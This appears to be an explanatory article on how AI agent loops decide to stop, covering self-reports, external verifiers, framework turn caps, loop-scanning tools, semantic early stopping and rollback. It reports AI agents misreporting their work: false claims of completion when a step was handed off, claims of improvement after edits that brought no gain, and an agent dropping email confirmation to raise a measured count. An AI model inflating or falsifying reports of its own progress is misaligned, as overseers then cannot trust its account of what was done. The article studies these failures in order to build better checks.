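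GPT-6 Astra made the opposite mistake, often reporting that the task was unfinished when it was done. About 60 of its 70 errors at that stage came before the customer had confirmed that the problem was solved, or after Astra had passed the customer to a human, so some of this caution was reasonable. Even so, a loop that waited for Astra to report that it had finished would often have kept running for no benefit. Astra also wrapped all its replies in a data format that the original software could not read. The figures for the two newest models come from a second reading with the wrapper removed, without which Astra would have scored zero at every stage.

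Whether a model reports a task as complete can also depend on who is responsible for the remaining work. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 percent, although the task was no closer to done. This is a particular risk for teams of agents, where one agent may report the whole task complete after finishing only its own part.

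### When a verifier decides

A separate verifier does not rely on the agent's own report, but it needs a way to check whether the work succeeded. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (July 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which an agent repeatedly edited a website to attract more sign-ups. After each edit, a simulator that the agent could not access calculated how many visitors from a fixed group would sign up. The original site got about 33 sign-ups. An evaluator then decided whether to keep the edit or undo it.

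The researchers compared three evaluators, each in three runs of six edits. The table shows the averages.

| Evaluator | Edits kept, out of six | Kept edits that brought no gain | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The agent's own report | 6.0 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read the files and changes | 3.0 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator's count | 2.7 | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

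The agent claimed an improvement after each of the 54 edits, but 30 of the edits left sign-ups unchanged or reduced them. A loop that ran until the agent saw nothing left to improve would therefore never have ended. The last row looks perfect partly because the evaluator is designed to keep only measured gains.

The stronger model was more selective than the agent, but it still accepted 40 percent of the edits that brought no gain and rejected 37.5 percent of the real improvements. For example, it approved a redesigned opening section as clean and easy to use, but sign-ups fell by 23 because the page had become heavier. The model could apply the usual conventions of web design but could not reliably predict how these simulated visitors would respond to them. Real visitors might respond differently, so the exact error rates may not hold for real websites.

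In a second task, the agent had to meet five requirements that anyone could check by reading the page, such as including an email field and writing 40 to 80 words of text. The same model made no false acceptances on this task. The agent's own report was still useless for deciding which edits to accept, since half of the edits the agent accepted brought the page no closer to the requirements.

One run shows how a measured result could end a loop. The first three edits raised sign-ups from 33 to 47, then 95, then 104. The next three lowered them to 98, 97 and 91, but the agent described each of these edits as an improvement. Software that stopped after two edits in a row without a measured gain would have ended the run after the fifth edit, and it could have restored the version with 104 sign-ups.

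A measurement can also mislead when it covers only part of the goal. In some runs the agent removed the step where visitors confirm their email address, and the simulator counted this as a gain. The stronger model rejected one such edit because it would allow unverified sign-ups, and a real business might object for the same reason.

### Caps and their defaults

A cap on turns or spending can stop a system without anyone judging its work. Some frameworks set a cap by default, and others require the developer to set it. The table compares the documentation of three widely used frameworks.

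| Framework | Normal ending | Default cap | At the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | A text reply of the required type with no tool call | 10 turns | An error, or a reply that the developer has prepared |
| Claude Agent SDK | A reply with no tool call | None | An error and no final reply |
| LangGraph | A stopping condition in the developer's design | A step limit that the developer can raise | An error |

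OpenAI's *Running agents* gives the rules for the first framework. The figure of 10 turns comes from Tessl's *core agents*, a third-party copy of the reference for version 0.6.0. Ten turns would be far too few for Codex, which may make hundreds of tool calls for one request.

According to Anthropic's *agent loop*, a run without limits continues until Claude finishes on its own. That is fine for a well-defined task, but a request such as "improve this codebase" has no obvious end. Developers can cap the number of turns or the spending, and Anthropic recommends setting a budget for agents in live use.

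LangGraph, from the company LangChain, represents an agent's work as a network of steps. To prevent infinite loops, it ends a run with an error when the run reaches its step limit, according to LangChain's *GraphRecursionError*. LangChain's *GRAPH RECURSION LIMIT* explains that reaching the limit often means the code contains such a loop, but a complex design can also reach it in normal use.

Other defaults vary widely. Wang and colleagues found a cap of 5 in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, 10 in the home-automation system Home Assistant, 20 in Vercel's AI SDK and 500 in OpenHands. Some of the variation makes sense because these products do different kinds of work, but a developer who keeps the default is using a number that someone chose without knowing the task.

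A cap on turns also controls spending only loosely, because later turns usually resend more text. The cap may not cover the whole loop either. Suppose a reviewer can send work back ten times, each revision can take ten turns, and each turn can try a request up to ten times. One task can then make 1,000 requests even though each cap is modest, and if the reviewer had no cap, the number of requests would have no limit.

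### Searching code for missing caps

Hou and colleagues found their 68 unbounded loops with IAL-Scan, a program that searches source code for "infinite agentic loops" (IALs). It maps how an agent's model calls, tools and stored messages feed into one another, then looks for cycles that could repeat costly steps. For each cycle, it checks whether a firm limit covers the whole path. It does not count an exit as a limit if the exit depends on the model's output, because the model might never produce that output.

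The scan flagged 74 loops. Human reviewers confirmed 68 of them, which came from 47 of the 6,549 projects, or 0.7 percent. The six false alarms all had caps that the program failed to recognize, such as a framework default. By checking reports from two other tools, the researchers found seven more loops that IAL-Scan had missed, so 68 is a minimum.

One confirmed loop was in a virtual assistant that the chipmaker Nvidia offers as a template. If the model returned an empty reply, the software added the instruction "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and asked again. It could repeat this without limit, and the conversation grew with every attempt.

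The scan doesn't detect whether a loop is making progress. A writer and a critic with a cap of 50 rounds would pass, even if the last 48 rounds only replaced one adequate phrase with another. Hou and colleagues deliberately excluded loops whose lack of progress shows only in the meaning of the text, because it isn't visible in the code. But reflection typically fails this way, since each round produces a new criticism and a new draft. The 0.7 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how many projects waste computation on checks that do have a cap.

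### When the text stops changing

The simplest way to detect a stall while an agent is running is to compare each output with earlier ones. An exact comparison catches an agent that repeats the same command, but it misses one that rewords the same answer. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, compares meanings instead. A small model converts each draft into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between one draft and the next is

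dₜ = 1 − cos(eₜ, eₜ₋₁)

Here eₜ is the embedding of draft t, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. The distance is zero when they point in the same direction. The distance costs almost nothing to calculate because the embedding model runs on the developer's own machine.

In each round a writer produces a draft and a critic comments on it. The software then goes through these tests in order:

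1. If this is the first draft, continue, because there is nothing to compare it with.
2. If the critic has approved the draft, stop.
3. If the distance has been below 0.06 for two rounds in a row, stop.
4. If a model acting as judge gives the new draft a quality score no higher than the previous one, stop.
5. If the loop has reached its maximum number of rounds, stop.

The last test guarantees that the loop runs for a limited number of rounds, because the round number goes up by one each time until it reaches the maximum. Developers can turn off the other tests but not this one. However, if a model call or tool never returns, the software never reaches the test, so each call also needs a time limit.

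In one example, the question was whether cypress and *Ajuga* are both genera of plants. The first draft had 16 words, and the next three had 82, 110 and 162. The distances between drafts were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the third test ended the loop at round four. This saved two of the six rounds that a loop with only the cap would have run, but the answer to a yes-or-no question had already grown tenfold.

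Shrivastava compared several stopping rules on 60 questions from HotpotQA. The writer and critic generated six drafts for every question, and Shrivastava applied each rule to those same drafts to see where it would stop. The sixth draft averaged 0.670 on a quality scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Change in quality score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stop when the critic approves | 6.0 | no change | 0 |
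| Stop when drafts stop changing | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| All the tests together | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Always stop after three drafts | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Always keep the first draft | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Pick the draft with the highest score | 2.7 | +170% | +0.115 |

Measuring distances saved 38 percent of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality. The full set of tests stopped sooner but used more than twice as many tokens as running all six rounds, because the judge had to score every draft.

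A cap of three rounds gave the same quality as measuring distances and used fewer tokens. Keeping the first draft scored highest of all the practical rules, so on these questions it was best not to start the loop. HotpotQA answers are short, however, and longer documents might benefit more from revision. The same small model, Llama-3.1-8B, was the writer, critic and judge, and its scores were too noisy to prove that quality stayed the same.

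The last row seems to show that the rules usually miss a much better draft, but some of the apparent gain is probably due to random variation in the judge's scores. If six drafts were equally good, that variation alone would still put the highest score well above the average. A second, independent judge would have to score the chosen drafts to show how much of the gain is real.

### When the agents agree

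The critic's approval is a simple form of agreement between agents. In Shrivastava's test, every run that could stop early only with that approval went to the cap of six. A critic whose job is to find faults can nearly always find another, even in a draft that won't get any better.

Agents can also agree too easily. Suppose two agents each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, 2 percent of their agreements are wrong. Now suppose they tend to fail on the same questions, so both are wrong 12 percent of the time. Suppose also that when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, as Kim and colleagues found. Then 9 percent of their agreements are wrong. Agreement is still useful evidence, but a loop that stops when the agents agree will accept more than four times as many errors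 as it would if their errors were independent.

### Going back to an earlier version

The rules so far decide when to stop but usually return the latest draft, which may be worse than an earlier one. *CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) describes a system that keeps every version. After each revision, it estimates how likely the answer is to be wrong and gives it an error score from 0 to 1. The score combines the agreement among five fresh solutions, the model's stated confidence in each step, and a check that each step follows from the one before.

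If a revision changes the error score by less than 0.05, the software treats the answer as settled and returns it. If the answer goes from A to B and back to A, the software returns the version with the lowest error score. If a revision raises the score by more than 0.1, the software restores the previous version. It allows at most three revisions.

Wu and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4 on 440 reasoning tasks, most of them built around a planted error. Asking the model to reconsider caused harmful corrections, which they call "overshoot," in 22.7 percent of tasks, compared with 8.2 percent for *CyberCorrect*. *CyberCorrect* also reduced oscillation from 14.5 to 3.6 percent and raised accuracy from 61.2 to 79.8 percent.

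The paper counts a harmful correction, or overshoot, when the system's own error score rises by more than 0.1, whether or not the answer was right before. The drop from 22.7 to 8.2 percent therefore doesn't measure a change in the corruption rate, which is how often a check makes a right answer wrong. Still, the higher accuracy suggests that the changes helped.

Restoring earlier versions accounted for only part of the improvement. Without it, overshoot was 15.6 percent and accuracy was 77.1 percent. Without the error detector, overshoot was 19.3 percent and accuracy was 72.4 percent, so finding the right fault to fix mattered more than undoing bad repairs. A rollback happens after the score has already risen, so it could lower overshoot either by preventing later mistakes or because the paper doesn't count rises that were rolled back.

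The test for a settled answer also has a weakness, because an error score that stays at 0.8 is just as stable as one that stays at 0.1. The software may therefore return an answer that it still rates as probably wrong. A safer version would add a warning to that answer.

### One exchange under different rules

Suppose a writer agent has to produce a function that calculates invoice discounts. A critic reviews each draft, and the developer has five tests. The pseudocode below combines several of the rules and keeps the best draft so far.

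```
best = none; best_score = -1; stale = 0
seen = empty list
draft = none; failures = none; feedback = none

for round = 1 to 6:
    if tokens_used + estimate_for_next_round > 40,000:
        return EXHAUSTED, best

    if round > 1:
        feedback = critic(task, draft, failures)
    draft = writer(task, draft, feedback)
    score, failures = run_tests(draft)

    if failures is empty:
        return SUCCESS, draft

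    if score > best_score:
        best = draft; best_score = score; stale = 0
    else:
        stale = stale + 1

    if draft is in seen or stale = 2:
        return STALLED, best

    add draft to seen

return EXHAUSTED, best
```

The first draft passes three of the five tests, failing on refunds and on invoices that total zero. The critic explains the refund error, and the second draft passes four. The critic then wrongly blames the way the function rounds its result for the remaining failure. The writer changes the rounding, and the third draft passes only three tests. The critic objects to the new rounding, so the writer restores the old version. The fourth draft is identical to the second, and two rounds have passed without a better score. The software stops, returns the second draft and reports that the work has stalled with one test still failing.

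Other rules would handle the same exchange differently. The table shows what each would do if the writer and critic kept switching between the two ways of rounding.

| Rule | Drafts written | Tests passed by the returned draft |
|---|---:|---:|
| The writer declares the first draft complete | 1 | 3 |
| The text changes very little twice in a row | 3 | 3 |
| The critic approves, with a cap of five rounds | 5 | 3 |
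| The critic approves, with a cap of six rounds | 6 | 4 |
| The pseudocode above | 4 | 4 |

The second rule stops at the wrong moment because the drafts differ by only a line or two, so their embeddings would be nearly the same even though one of the edits broke the function. The third and fourth rules both return whatever the writer produced last, so the quality of the result depends on whether the cap is odd or even.

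The pseudocode also does better because it has tests to run. For an essay, the developer might have to use a model's score instead, and the loop could then stop for the wrong reasons or keep the wrong draft. Even a function that passes every test may not work, as the Reflexion experiments on short Python exercises showed.

### Stopping too soon

A low cap saves money but can end a run that was still improving. When Wu and colleagues varied the maximum number of revisions, accuracy rose from 73.4 percent with one to 78.2 with two and 79.8 with three, then leveled off at 79.6 with four. The best cap also depends on the task. On Shrivastava's questions the first draft was best, while the household agents in the Reflexion experiments kept improving until the twelfth attempt.

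As a made-up example, suppose an agent can complete 80 of 100 tasks, with a 30 percent chance of success in each round, and can never complete the other 20. With a cap of six rounds per task, it completes about 71 tasks in 355 rounds, or five rounds per success. Raising the cap to ten lets it complete about seven more tasks but takes another 104 rounds, or about 15 per additional success. The agent spends 80 of those extra rounds on the tasks it can never complete. If the software could recognize these tasks as stalled, raising the cap would add far fewer rounds.

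Agents can also stop too soon when they have no cap. One version of the phone-support tests by Wang and colleagues had no simulated customer, and the run ended when the model signalled that it was done. In this version, GPT-4.1 scored zero on 63 of 114 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 30. The model's signal was therefore poor evidence of success. Some of these runs may have failed for other reasons, so the figures don't show how many stopped early.

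Reaching a cap doesn't show whether the agent succeeded or failed. In Anthropic's framework, the agent needs one turn for each round of tool calls and another for its final reply. If it finishes the job with a tool call on its last permitted turn, the run ends with an error and no reply. Whoever receives the error has to inspect the work to find out whether it is complete.

For this reason, Macedo recommends that every loop report how it ended. The possible outcomes are success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled and exhausted. Running out of budget never counts as success. Of the fifty public loop designs Macedo classified, 74 percent named their possible endings. OpenAI's framework lets developers do something similar by replacing the error at the turn limit with a message that the agent couldn't finish. A person or another agent then knows that the work still needs attention.
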